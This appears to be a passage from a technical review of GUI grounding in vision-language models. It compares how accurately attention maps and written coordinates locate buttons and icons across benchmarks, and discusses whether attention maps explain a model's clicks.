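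Xu and colleagues suspect that the model's earlier training included few images with these shapes. They had no data on the training images to confirm this, but performance also drops on very wide images, to 59.2% at 4:1, which supports their explanation.

Tall crops probably didn't require more precise coordinates. The item count falls steadily as the crops get narrower, which suggests that the crops kept the screenshot's full height and lost only width. If so, a line of text would take up about the same share of the crop's height as at 4:3.

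The missing location might still be recoverable without attention. If the written boxes on tall crops were consistently too high, for example, a simple correction could fix many of them. Xu and colleagues don't report the direction of the errors.

Shape also can't explain the whole gain on ScreenSpot. Accuracy on desktop text rose from 62.4% to 82.5%, although desktop screens are usually wide.

The advantage is much less useful in a weaker model. With Qwen-VL-Chat on OCG's 4:3 crops, TAG reached 10.2% accuracy, compared with 2.7% for the boxes the model wrote, so it still missed about nine in ten targets. Either the model's attention rarely contained the location, or TAG's way of selecting heads didn't suit this model.

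### Right region, wrong answer

Research on photographs supports part of the claim. In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) tested whether models attend to the right part of a picture even when they answer the question wrongly. They gave BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL 4,370 questions from TextVQA, a dataset about text in photographs, each with a labelled box around the text that answers it.

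They took the attention from the token where the answer begins, averaged it over the heads in each layer, and traced it back to the image patches. Some patches attract attention whatever the question is. To correct for this, they divided each patch's attention by the amount it received when the prompt was "Write a general description of the image." If $r_j$ is this relative attention at patch $j$ and $B$ is the labelled box, their measure is

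$$\text{attention ratio} = \frac{\sum_{j \in B} r_j}{\text{average of } \sum_{j \in B'} r_j \text{ over all boxes } B' \text{ of the same size}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the labelled box received as much relative attention as an average box of its size. The average ratio was clearly above 1 in most layers of all four models, and about as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

The models seem to have had more trouble reading small text than finding it. LLaVA-1.5 answered 39.4% of questions correctly when the labelled box covered less than 0.5% of the picture, and 50.7% when it covered at least 5%. When Zhang and colleagues added an enlarged crop around the box, accuracy on the smallest targets rose to 70.0%.

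Crops chosen using LLaVA-1.5's own relative attention also raised its score from 47.8% to 55.2% on TextVQA and from 42.4% to 62.3% on V\*, a benchmark with very high-resolution images.

These results show that attention can favour the right region when the output is wrong, but not that it locates targets better than written coordinates, because the models only had to answer questions, not write locations. The attention ratio is also a much easier test to pass than a click. If the labelled box gets 2% of the relative attention and an average box gets 1%, the ratio is 2, but the patch with the most attention could still be outside the labelled box. Some of the wrong answers were also nearly right. One model answered "ama" for a sign that read "moma", so it had evidently found the sign.

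### When the answer format is the problem

Written coordinates can also score low because of how the evaluators ask for them. Li, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Auxiliary Reasoning Unleashes GUI Grounding in VLMs*, compared attention with several kinds of written answer in Google's open Gemma-3 models. For attention, they averaged the last instruction token's attention over all the heads in a layer and checked whether the strongest point fell inside the target. The figures are click accuracy on ScreenSpot in percent.

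| Source of the click | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Written coordinates | 9.6 | 5.0 |
| Attention, average result over all layers | 9.3 | 10.1 |
| Attention, one chosen layer | 29.0 | 28.5 |
| Written coordinates, with a ruled grid on the screenshot | 26.3 | 13.2 |
| Written grid-cell numbers, with a zoom step | 32.0 | 22.1 |

Attention from one chosen layer is about three times as accurate as written coordinates in the larger model and almost six times as accurate in the smaller one. But Li and colleagues chose that layer empirically for each model, so its score may be somewhat inflated. In the larger model, attention from a typical layer is no more accurate than the written coordinates.

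The ruled grid adds lines every 100 units and a scale along each edge of the screenshot. Both models still write coordinates in a single pass, but the larger model's written coordinates come within three points of the accuracy of attention from the chosen layer. The larger model could evidently use the target's location in its written answer once the image provided a scale. The smaller model benefits less, and its attention still leads its written coordinates by 15 points.

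The grid-cell method divides the screenshot into 64 numbered cells. The model names the cells that contain the target, then repeats the process on an enlarged crop. This raised the ScreenSpot-v2 score of Google's commercial model Gemini-3.1-Pro from 11.7% to 95.2%, though the lower score appears to come from a sample of only 128 items. The model therefore has most of the location information it needs, and its 11.7% may mainly reflect a mismatch between the requested coordinates and the format it learned in training.

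### The conflicting scores for Qwen2.5-VL

For Qwen2.5-VL, the answer depends on which score for written coordinates one accepts, because Ma et al. and Zhou et al. list very different scores for the same models on ScreenSpot-v2. The table also includes scores from *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect*, which tested the larger model. All figures are click accuracy in percent.

| Model and method | Listed by | ScreenSpot | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro |
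|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, attention map only | Ma and colleagues | 58.5 | 54.7 | 8.0 |
| 3B, written coordinates | Ma and colleagues | 46.9 | 55.0 | 16.1 |
| 3B, written coordinates | Zhou and colleagues | – | 80.9 | 16.1 |
| 3B, full Trifuse | Ma and colleagues | 81.1 | 82.6 | 18.9 |
| 7B, written coordinates | Ma and colleagues | 78.6 | 76.6 | 26.8 |
| 7B, written coordinates | Zhou and colleagues | – | 88.8 | 26.8 |
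| 7B, written coordinates | *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* | 84.7 | 88.0 | 27.3 |
| 7B, full Trifuse | Ma and colleagues | 86.2 | 86.9 | 29.7 |

In Ma and colleagues' results, the smaller model's attention is more accurate than its written coordinates on ScreenSpot, equally accurate on ScreenSpot-v2 and less accurate on ScreenSpot-Pro. In Zhou and colleagues' results, it is 26 points less accurate on ScreenSpot-v2.

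The two papers list identical scores for these models on ScreenSpot-Pro and OSWorld-G, which suggests that both took them from the same published results. Zhou and colleagues say that most of their baselines come from the original papers. Ma and colleagues don't say whether they ran Qwen2.5-VL themselves or copied its scores.

The prompt could explain the lower scores. Ma and colleagues' prompt for the three ScreenSpot benchmarks tells the model to identify the region that best matches the instruction, but doesn't specify a coordinate format. The format doesn't matter when the click comes from attention, but a model answering in text could return a point, a box or a description. *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reproduces the ScreenSpot-Pro prompt for Qwen2.5-VL, which is much more specific and requests only JSON with a point and a label.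 It isn't clear which prompt produced Ma and colleagues' baseline.

Evaluators also have to extract the numbers correctly. *Ponder & Press* (2024) reports that models without interface training often surround their coordinates with other text, and it finds them with a search pattern that covers several notations. Its ScreenSpot evaluation uses fractions of the screen between 0 and 1, whereas Qwen2.5-VL writes pixel positions. Resizing can also cause errors. If the software shrinks a screenshot from 2,560 to 1,280 pixels wide, a target at pixel 2,000 moves to pixel 1,000. An evaluator who forgets to scale the answer back up will record a miss even if the model was right.

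The higher scores are more credible. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* used a prompt suited to each model and got 88.0% with the 7-billion-parameter version, less than one percentage point below Zhou and colleagues' figure.

For the smaller version, the evidence is indirect. UI-R1 started from the same model and trained on only 136 images. If the untrained model scored 55.0% on ScreenSpot-v2 and 16.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, this training added 30 points on the first benchmark but less than 2 on the second. If it scored 80.9% on ScreenSpot-v2, the gain there was 4.5 points, which is more plausible. The training might also have taught the model the expected answer format, but then 55.0% would still understate how well the untrained model could locate targets.

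Even the 16.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro may be an underestimate. *Adaptive Vision-Language Model Routing for Computer Use Agents* (2026) lists 24.2% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 29.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model, and attributes both scores to the Qwen developers. The smaller model's written coordinates are therefore two to three times as accurate as its attention map on this benchmark. The true gap may be larger, because the attention score probably includes a second, zoomed-in pass.

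Trifuse also seems to achieve less when compared with the higher baselines. Even with text recognition, icon captions and a second pass, its accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 is only 1.7 points above the smaller model's written coordinates and 1.9 points below the larger model's. The results on ScreenSpot-Pro are similarly close. On OSWorld-G, however, Trifuse is 8.0 and 9.7 points ahead of the two models' written coordinates in Chen and colleagues' tests.

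Qwen2.5-VL's attention may still find some targets that its coordinates miss. If the smaller model writes the wrong location for 19.1% of ScreenSpot-v2 items, its attention could be right on all of those items or none of them. Counting the ones it gets right would test the claim more directly than comparing total scores, but Ma and colleagues don't report that number.

### What better coordinate training changed

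Attention is clearly more accurate than written coordinates only in models that write coordinates poorly, at least in the format the test required. MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 is the best example, especially on tall screens. Gemma-3 shows the same pattern, though attention's advantage in the larger version nearly disappears with a ruled grid. In Qwen-VL-Chat, attention does better than written coordinates but is still too inaccurate to be useful.

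Newer models write coordinates much more accurately, as successive generations of the Qwen family show. The figures are click accuracy in percent, without zooming.

| Model | ScreenSpot | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 5.2 | – |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 55.3 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.7 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.8 | 54.8 |

The ScreenSpot scores for the two oldest models come from Xu et al. and Zhou et al., and the 1.6% comes from Li et al., who created ScreenSpot-Pro. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* is the source for the other scores. Training on coordinates and interfaces probably explains part of the improvement, but the newer models also have better vision and language abilities, and these scores don't show how much each factor contributed.

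On ScreenSpot-v2, Qwen3-VL-8B's written coordinates score 92.1% in Zhou and colleagues' table and 93.7% in *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect*. GUI-AIMA's attention map reaches only 92.1% even with training. An untrained attention map would therefore have very little room to improve on the written coordinates on this benchmark.

Converting positions to coordinates more accurately may not help much either. *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping* (2025) added direct support for this step to a version of Qwen2.5-VL, and accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 rose only from 88.2% to 89.0%.

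Attention can still be better than written coordinates for choosing where to zoom. In *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect*, the model describes what to look for, and attention from that description selects the crops. After seeing the crops, the model writes the coordinates of the final location. In one test on ScreenSpot-Pro, the model wrote the crop coordinates instead, with the same maximum number of crops and the same voting rule. Accuracy with Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 52.5% to 46.6%, even though this model is fairly good at writing click coordinates. With Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy fell only from 68.7% to 68.1%, or about nine of 1,581 items.

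## Why are icons and small targets missed?

TAG found 88.3% of the text targets on ScreenSpot's phone screenshots but only 29.3% of the icons. Across all three platforms, its accuracy works out to 80.9% for text and 29.0% for icons. Trifuse's attention map, used alone, is less accurate than TAG on text, at 66.5%, but much more accurate on icons, at 48.7%.

Models also miss icons more often than text when they write out locations directly, so reading attention did not create the gap. When TAG's base model wrote out bounding boxes, it found 40.3% of the text targets on phones and 14.0% of the icons. Zhou and colleagues list Qwen3-VL-8B, which writes out coordinates, at 71.1% for text and 22.8% for icons on ScreenSpot-Pro.

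### Matching words and recognising icons

A text target often displays the same words as the instruction, so the model only has to match them. Trifuse's text map does little more than match words, and it is about seven times as accurate on text as on icons. The caption map also describes icons in words, and its gap between text and icons is only about 7 points, although both scores are low. TAG's results also fit this explanation, because naming the element first helped far more with mobile text than with mobile icons. None of these papers reports a direct test, which would compare the same button with and without its label.

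Training on text recognition could also favour text over icons. Xu and colleagues say this training is the likely reason their base model produced better bounding boxes than older general models. Testing whether it favours text would require training the same model with and without that data and comparing the gaps in accuracy between text and icons.

Icons may also require an extra inference, from what a button does to what it looks like. Li and colleagues, who built ScreenSpot-Pro, think this is especially hard in professional software because its toolbars have too many functions to describe in words, its designers assume that users know the symbols, and many of the symbols rarely appear on the web pages used for training.

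Xie and colleagues came closest to testing this. They rewrote the OSWorld-G instructions to describe appearance instead of function, so a request to open the filter function for the search settings became one to click the button with a funnel icon to the right of the "search settings" bar. Accuracy generally rose. But the new wording also gives a position and a nearby label to match, and the reported gains combine text and icons, so they don't show how much of the icon gap comes from having to infer an icon's appearance from its function.

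TAG's icon results suggest that inferring the icon from the instruction isn't the only difficulty. The model turns the instruction into keywords such as "smilie icon" before TAG reads the attention, yet icon accuracy barely improves. Either the keywords are often wrong, or attention from the right keywords often misses the icon. Xu and colleagues don't report how often the keywords were right.

Zhou and colleagues trained GUI-AIMA on three amounts of data, and the results are better evidence that models lack knowledge of icons. The figures are click accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro in percent, without zooming.

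| Training instructions | Text | Icons |
|---|---|---|
| 45,000 | 61.0 | 14.9 |
| 259,000 | 62.0 | 30.0 |
| 509,000 | 62.1 | 40.2 |

The base model and the patch size stayed the same. Text accuracy hardly changed, while icon accuracy nearly tripled. Much of the original icon gap therefore came from something the model could learn from examples. The last 250,000 instructions came from desktop software, which may resemble the benchmark. We also can't tell from the scores whether the model learned what the icons mean or just how to tell them apart.

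### When an icon is smaller than a patch

Size is a separate problem. Each visual token in Qwen2.5-VL's attention map covers a patch of 28 by 28 input pixels. If the software halves the width and height of a 3840 by 2160 screenshot before input, a 24-pixel icon becomes 12 pixels wide, less than half the width of a patch.

Even if the strongest patch in the attention map always contains the icon's centre, a click at the centre of that patch can miss the icon. The click can be off by 14 input pixels on each axis, which is 28 pixels on the original screen, while the icon extends only 12 screen pixels from its centre.

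If the target can lie anywhere relative to the grid, the chance of a hit depends on its input width $w$ and height $h$:

$$P(\text{hit}) = \min\left(1, \frac{w}{28}\right) \times \min\left(1, \frac{h}{28}\right).$$

The next table applies this to three targets on the same screen. The last column assumes a second pass like Trifuse's, which doubles the target's size at input.

| Target | Size on screen | Size at input | Chance of a hit | After the second pass |
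|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icon | 24 × 24 | 12 × 12 | 18% | 73% |
| Text label | 120 × 24 | 60 × 12 | 43% | 86% |
| Square with the average area in ScreenSpot-Pro | 76 × 76 | 38 × 38 | 100% | 100% |

A text label of the same height is therefore more than twice as easy to hit as the icon, even if the model interprets both equally well. This difference in size can explain part of the accuracy gap between text and icons.

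Li and colleagues report that the average target in ScreenSpot-Pro covers 0.07% of the screen, about ten times the area of the 24-pixel icon. The grid would not prevent a hit on a square target of that size. But a few large targets can raise the average, and many targets are long and thin. A target of 200 by 29 screen pixels has the average area but only a 52% chance of a hit, because it is about half a patch tall.

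In the original ScreenSpot, the average target covers 2.01% of the screenshot. On a 1920 by 1080 input, a square of that area would be about 204 pixels wide, or seven patches. *GUI-Libra* notes that most ScreenSpot-v2 screenshots are below 2560 by 1440, while those in ScreenSpot-Pro go up to 5120 by 2880. The patch grid is therefore a much weaker explanation for the icons TAG and Trifuse miss on ScreenSpot than for misses on ScreenSpot-Pro.

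Clicking the centre of a region, as TAG does, can be more precise than clicking the centre of one patch. If an icon straddles two patches and both pass the threshold, the click lands on the border between them. If a map marked every patch the 12-pixel icon touched, and no others, the click would hit the icon 73% of the time without zooming.

The coarse grid also makes neighbouring icons hard to separate. In the halved screenshot, one patch covers 56 by 56 screen pixels, so a block of four 24-pixel icons can fit inside it and share one attention value. Zhou and colleagues show a case in which GUI-AIMA finds the right part of a crowded toolbar but picks the wrong icon, which they attribute to the coarse grid.

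Enlarging the image helps, but icons are still missed more often than text. Trifuse's second pass added 10.1 points for text on ScreenSpot and only 6.4 for icons. Li and colleagues found a larger difference between text and icon gains with OS-Atlas-7B, a model trained for grounding that writes out its answers. A second pass on a 1024 by 1024 crop around the first answer raised its accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 28.1% to 55.7% for text, but only from 4.0% to 15.1% for icons. Some of those crops probably missed the target, so the remaining errors can't all come from failing to recognise an enlarged icon.

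### Near misses and wrong elements

A click just outside the right button and a click on the wrong button both count as misses, but they need different fixes. To separate them, Zhou and colleagues expanded each target's box by one, three and five patches and counted how many of GUI-AIMA's misses on ScreenSpot-Pro would then have been hits. The counts below include each miss only at the smallest expansion that would have made it a hit.

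| Method | One patch | Three patches | Five patches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 158 | 92 | 56 | 306 |
| Second pass on a crop, not enlarged | 123 | 83 | 43 | 249 |
| Second pass on a crop, enlarged twofold | 39 | 63 | 45 | 147 |

The paper doesn't specify which version of GUI-AIMA produced these counts. If it was one of the two published versions, which miss about 730 and 794 of the 1,581 items, the 306 near misses are roughly two-fifths of all errors. The share would be lower for a weaker version, which may have been used, since zooming gave a larger net gain in this analysis (182 items) than in either published result. Either way, most misses were more than five patches away, probably on another element. Some of the closer misses must also have been on the wrong element, since five patches can span several toolbar icons.

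Enlarging the crop removes three-quarters of the one-patch misses but only a fifth of those in the five-patch group. This is expected from the geometry, since smaller patches correct small offsets but do much less for a click in the wrong place. Part of the drop could be a measurement effect if a patch in the enlarged crop covers a shorter distance on the screen.

Cropping without enlargement corrected 156 predictions but made 107 correct ones wrong. Cropping removes distractions, but it can also remove context the model needs.

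These errors come from a trained model, and an untrained map may well have a larger share of distant errors. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues sorted their misses this way.

Attention to the background can explain some clicks on the wrong element. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *V2P*, studied this in GUI-Actor, another trained grounder. Because softmax weights sum to 1, any weight on the background is unavailable to the target. If the target patch has weight $A_k$ and another patch has weight $A_i$ and score $s_i$, then

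$$\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial s_i} = -A_k A_i.$$

When the target has a weight of 0.3, raising a distracting patch's score by 0.1 lowers the target's weight by about 0.006 if the distractor's weight is 0.2, but by only 0.00003 if it is 0.001. A few strong distractors therefore lower the target's weight far more than many faint ones do.

V2P adds a training penalty for attention outside the labelled box, with more weight on the patches that compete most with the target for attention. It also replaces GUI-Actor's uniform labels with labels that peak at the centre of the box. With the same training data and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 44.6% to 52.5%.

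Chen and colleagues then sorted 182 items that V2P got right and GUI-Actor got wrong. They attributed 92 of GUI-Actor's errors to background distraction, 65 to confusion between a target's centre and its edges, and 25 to other causes. The sample includes only the errors that V2P corrected, about a fifth of GUI-Actor's total, so these proportions don't describe its errors as a whole. In the ablation, confusion between centre and edges appeared to matter more than background distraction. Removing the centre-peaked labels lowered the score by 5.0 points, and also removing the background penalty lowered it by another 3.2.

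Small targets remained difficult. On ScreenSpot-Pro, V2P found 23.8% of targets in the smallest size group, up from 17.5% for GUI-Actor, and 66.6% in the largest, up from 60.3%. The gain was 6.3 points in both groups, so V2P did not help small targets more than large ones. On ScreenSpot-v2, accuracy on the smallest group rose from 50.0% to 60.0%, but those percentages could come from as few as ten items.

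Some wrong clicks come mainly from choosing the wrong element, rather than from low resolution or stray attention. V2P sometimes focuses sharply on an icon that resembles the target but has a different function. In a screenshot of Word, GUI-AIMA chose a button that had the right function but couldn't be clicked, and ignored the open "Paragraph" window.

### Targets that are not on the screen

Softmax gives every visual token a positive weight, so an attention map has no value that means "absent". Some patch always has the highest weight, and the click goes there even if the instruction is to click Firefox and Firefox isn't on the screen.

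Trifuse's rescaling, like TAG's, hides how weak a peak is. In the earlier example of four visual tokens, it turns weights of about 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04 into 1, 0.09, 0 and 0. If the target is absent and the scores before the softmax are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, the weights are almost equal, at 0.27 for the first token and 0.24 for each of the others. But the rescaled map is 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the peak looks even clearer than in the first example.

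Trifuse can't decline to give a location, so it fails all 54 OSWorld-G items whose target is absent, which limits its possible accuracy to 90.4%. This explains little of why Trifuse's gains are smaller on OSWorld-G, although Ma and colleagues offer it as an explanation. TAG can't decline either, and leaving out those items would increase Trifuse 3B's lead over TAG only from 13.4 to 14.8 points, still below its leads of 15.9 to 31.4 points on the other three benchmarks.

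Models that write their answers can decline a request that doesn't match the screenshot, but most don't. In Xie and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-VL scored 0% on these requests at all three sizes, as did Operator, OpenAI's computer-use agent. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, at 38.9%. Xie and colleagues' own Jedi models reached only 7.4%, even though their training data included more than 2.6 million examples of such requests.

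The benchmark counts a click on an absent target as one ordinary miss, but for an agent it can be worse, because the click may open or change something in a way the agent can't undo. Before rescaling the map, a training-free method could check how much attention the image receives or how widely that attention is scattered. Chen and colleagues saw widely dispersed attention in some of V2P's failures and interpreted it as low confidence. But V2P also clicked on lookalike icons with high confidence, and such a check can miss these errors because the map can still have a sharp peak when the screen contains a convincing substitute for the missing target.

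## Does a correct attention map show what the model relies on when it clicks?

If the attention map for "take a photo" peaks on the Camera button, a reader might draw any of these conclusions:

- The location is readable. Someone who has the map can find the button.
- The model uses the location. Attention to the button affects the answer that the model writes.
- The map explains the click. The model chose this point because of the attention in the map, and different attention would have produced a different click.

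Click accuracy shows only that the location can be read from the attention map. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change something inside the model and check whether the answer changes. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) makes a similar distinction between linear probing and activation patching. Linear probing trains a simple classifier to find information in a model's internal vectors, whether or not the model uses it. Reading an attention map is closer to probing than to activation patching, which copies an internal value from one run of the model into another and measures the effect on the output.

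Explaining a single click is even harder. If redirecting attention changed the model's answer on 60% of screens, attention would matter in general, but any particular click could be on one of the 40% of screens where the answer stayed the same.

TAG and Trifuse make these claims easy to confuse because each uses a hand-written rule that determines the click entirely from the attention map. Without this rule, the model would write coordinates, which might depend on quite different attention heads.

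### What a correct click proves

Attention maps clearly contain some information about the target's location. The average ScreenSpot target covers about 2% of the screen, so random clicks would hit the target about 2% of the time, while Trifuse's attention map alone scores 58.5%. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the map scores 8.0%, more than 100 times what random clicks would score.

Random clicks are a weak comparison, though, because a large or colourful button may attract attention whatever the instruction says. A better control would use the map from an unrelated instruction. ScreenSpot has about two items per screenshot, so researchers could take the map for one item and score it against the other item's target. If these maps often peaked on the wrong item's target, such as the Camera button when the instruction was "open the gallery", some of the measured accuracy would not depend on the instruction.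 Neither Xu and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues report this test. The closest equivalent is the correction in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, which divides the attention map by the one a general prompt produces, but that study used photographs and didn't score clicks.

Another useful control would be a random set of heads. The TAG and Trifuse papers compare their selected heads with all heads, and sometimes with a single head or a range of layers. They don't report results for ten or six heads picked at random, so part of the gain from selection could come from averaging fewer maps.

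Of the possible controls, plain text matching has come closest to being run. Trifuse's text map finds little more than half as many of ScreenSpot's text targets as its attention map does, but the token it matches against may not name the target. A stronger version would click the on-screen text most similar to TAG's description, such as "Camera". On OCG, this would probably find nearly every target, because a text recogniser supplied both the queries and the correct boxes. TAG's 84.5% on OCG shows that attention can find written words, but a simple text search could find them too.

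### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were already arguing about this in 2019, using much smaller models. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied networks for tasks such as classifying film reviews, in which a single attention layer assigns a weight to each word. They compared these weights with other measures of importance, such as how much the output changed when they removed a word, and found mostly weak correlations. They also often found very different attention weights that left the output almost unchanged. If the model still classifies a review as negative when the weight moves from "terrible" to "the", the original weight on "terrible" is a poor explanation of the result.

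Wiegreffe and Pinter objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had picked new weights separately for each review while leaving the rest of the model fixed. A real model computes its weights from its parameters and may be unable to produce the substitutes. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention, the attention could not move as far from the original as the substitutes had. The original weights also improved the predictions of a simpler model that processed each word without its context. On some datasets, however, equal weights for all words worked nearly as well as learned ones, so attention there could explain very little. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention can offer one possible explanation without being the only one.

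TAG and Trifuse resemble the test with the simpler model. Both take attention weights from a trained model and show that a different procedure can do something useful with them, which is good evidence that the weights contain information. Jain and Wallace's test would be to give a model very different attention on a screenshot and see whether it still writes the same coordinates. Neither paper includes such a test.

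A vision-language model also does much more computation between attention and output. The output depends on hundreds of heads across many layers, and each map uses only a small fraction of them. After the early layers, a visual token's vector can contain information from earlier parts of the screenshot, so attention to the Camera button's position may pick up information from those parts as well as from the button.

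Attention weights don't show how much each token contributes to a head's output. Suppose a head gives the button a weight of 0.5 and a nearby label a weight of 0.1. If the label's value vector is ten times as long as the button's, the label contributes twice as much.

Even a head with highly concentrated attention may have little effect on the answer. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) examined a model for tabular data and found two first-layer heads with almost equally concentrated attention. Disabling one had a large effect on the output, while disabling the other had almost none. Trifuse chooses heads by a similar measure of concentration, so its six heads could include some that the model barely uses.

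### Does the model choose the target before it writes?

*What Happens Before Decoding?* tracks attention from the last token of the sequence as Qwen3-VL-8B processes a screenshot and writes coordinates. At each step $t$, it averages this attention over heads and layers and calculates the centre of the attention and its spread:

$$\mu_t = \sum_i a_t(i)\,p_i, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \sum_i a_t(i)\,\lVert p_i - \mu_t\rVert^2.$$

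Here $p_i$ is the position of visual token $i$, and $a_t(i)$ is the attention it receives. These formulas assume that the weights sum to 1 over the image, although the paper has no mention of rescaling them. Another measure in the paper is the distance from the centre of attention to the centre of the target, as a fraction of the screen's diagonal.

On ScreenSpot-Pro, attention is widely spread at the end of prefill, then narrows sharply at the first generated token as its centre moves closer to the target. The centre then stays near the target for correct clicks but much farther away for wrong ones. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B shows the same pattern, and so do both models on OSWorld-G and MMBench-GUI. The paper concludes that the model selects the target during prefill and that later steps rarely correct a bad choice.

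The measurements also fit other explanations. Since attention becomes concentrated only after prefill, the model could be making its final choice at the first generated token. The centre of attention can be misleading. If half the attention is on a button at the left edge and half on one at the right edge, the centre falls in the middle of the screen, where there may be nothing. When attention is widely scattered, its centre is usually near the middle of the screen, so the distance from that centre to the target mostly reflects how far the target is from the middle. Wrong clicks could start with a larger distance simply because targets near the edges are harder to find.

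The gap between correct and wrong clicks is even less informative after the model has written the first coordinate digits. If it has started to write the wrong position, those digits may cause it to attend there, rather than the attention causing the digits. According to the paper's appendix, spread and centre describe the attention and don't directly measure target selection.

The paper's method, Re-Prefill, provides some causal evidence because it changes the computation. After the first prefill, it keeps the visual tokens that rank in the top 20% for attention in at least a tenth of the layers. It then puts these tokens and the instruction's vectors from the first pass in front of the screenshot and instruction, and runs the prefill again. The table shows click accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro in percent. Every version also zooms in on its first prediction.

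| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No second prefill | 65.8 |
| Visual tokens from the first pass repeated, no second prefill | 66.0 |
| Second prefill with randomly chosen tokens | 69.1 |
| Second prefill with all visual tokens | 69.4 |
| Second prefill with high-attention tokens | 70.1 |

Re-Prefill gains 4.3 points when it selects tokens by attention and 3.3 when it selects them at random, a difference of about 16 of the 1,581 items. Selecting by attention is only 0.7 points better than using all tokens. Across 20 combinations of the two selection thresholds, accuracy ranged from 69.2% to 70.1%, so the weakest combination did slightly worse than using all tokens.

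Much of the gain may come from token order. In the second prefill, the instruction's vectors come before the new copy of the screenshot, so the visual tokens can attend to them, which they can't do in an ordinary run. This would explain why even random tokens work well. The experiment therefore shows that processing the screenshot again before writing helps the model, but it is little evidence that the model relies on the regions it attended to most.

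### Equal attention, different accuracy

*Decoupling What from Where* gives a direct example of attention not matching accuracy. It fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-2B on recorded phone tasks to write the coordinates of an action. The baseline model received only the screenshot and goal. Another version also received the type of action, such as a click or scroll, as a small learned vector added to the text tokens. The paper measured how much of each model's image attention fell within 0.10 of the target, with each side of the screen scaled to length 1.

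| Measurement on 120 screens | Baseline | With action type |
|---|---|---|
| Attention near the target, correct horizontal coordinate supplied | 11.7% | 11.1% |
| Attention near the target, model's own horizontal coordinate | 8.6% | 9.2% |
| Predictions within 0.10 of the target | 25.8% | 35.8% |

Both models put almost the same share of their attention near the target, well above the 2.6% expected by chance, but the version with the action type found 43 targets and the baseline found 31. The amount of attention near the target therefore can't by itself explain the difference in accuracy.

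The result doesn't rule out a role for attention, because the probe was coarse. It used one training run of each model and averaged all the heads in a single layer, which could hide a few heads that matter. It also measured only the attention near the target. Two models could have equal shares of attention there even if one spread the rest thinly and the other put 30% on a wrong button. Only the first model's map would then peak in the right place.

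The paper also tested the models with the wrong action type. In the version with the added vector, attention near the target fell from 11.1% to 6.4% or 4.9%, depending on which wrong type it received. Accuracy, measured in a larger test with five training runs, fell from 27.5% to 5.4% or 9.9%. The two falls may be linked, but the wrong type could also have damaged attention and accuracy separately. The two also didn't fall in proportion. In another version, which received the action type as an extra token at the start of the prompt, the wrong type reduced attention near the target only from 9.5% to about 8%, while accuracy fell from 24.2% to 7.9% or 15.5%.

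### Redirecting the attention itself

A stronger test is to change the attention weights directly. Gandikota and Bau did this in Qwen3-VL-8B, using strips of six comic panels placed side by side. They asked the model about each panel in turn and looked for heads whose attention followed the question. Their score for head $k$ is

$$\text{gaze score}(k) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{p=1}^{6} A^k_{p,p},$$

where $A^k_{p,p}$ is the share of the head's attention that goes to panel $p$ when the question is about panel $p$. A head that always puts 60% of its attention on the first panel scores 0.10. One that puts 60% on whichever panel the question mentions scores 0.60. The score therefore has a control for unrelated questions built in, which TAG's and Trifuse's rules for choosing heads lack.

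They called the 100 highest-scoring heads gaze heads and forced their image attention onto one chosen panel of the strip by changing the attention scores before the softmax. They then asked the model what the main event in the strip was. Another model, Claude Sonnet, judged which panel the answer described. The table gives the percentage of 3,000 trials in which the answer matched the chosen panel.

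| Heads redirected | 10 heads | 100 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze heads | 45.3 | 83.1 |
| Heads with unusually high total image attention | 10.0 | 69.0 |
| Localisation heads | 24.3 | 60.2 |
| Random heads | 9.8 | 14.6 |

A judge picking panels at random would score 16.7%. Redirecting randomly chosen heads scored lower because answers that hardly change count as misses. Redirecting all 1,152 heads scored 0.9% because the model mostly produced nonsense, which may have happened because redirecting every head towards one panel also takes attention away from the text.

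The results show that attention in these heads can determine what the model describes. They are also relevant to how TAG and Trifuse choose heads. TAG keeps ten heads with high total image attention, but redirecting ten heads chosen by a similar rule worked no better than redirecting random ones. Redirecting localisation heads, whose attention is strong and concentrated, worked better, but much less well than redirecting gaze heads. The comparison is approximate because TAG uses a different model and chooses heads separately for each token.

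Kang and colleagues located 87.2% of the objects in RefCOCO with maps from three of LLaVA-1.5-13B's heads. Yet redirecting this model's gaze heads steered at most 39.0% of its descriptions to the chosen panel. A location can evidently be easy to read from a model whose answers are hard to steer in this way. The model's low image resolution may also have contributed to the weak steering, since a wide comic strip loses a lot of detail when it is shrunk to a small square.

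Describing a panel is very different from clicking a button. Each panel fills about a sixth of the image, and the model only has to report what is in it. To click, the model has to write a small element's position as digits, possibly using other heads. Gandikota and Bau found that the method also works on photographed objects only 27 to 32 pixels wide, about the size of an icon. Redirecting gaze heads made the model name the chosen object in 61.7% of cases, compared with 18.6% for other heads. But the model still only had to name the object, not give its position.

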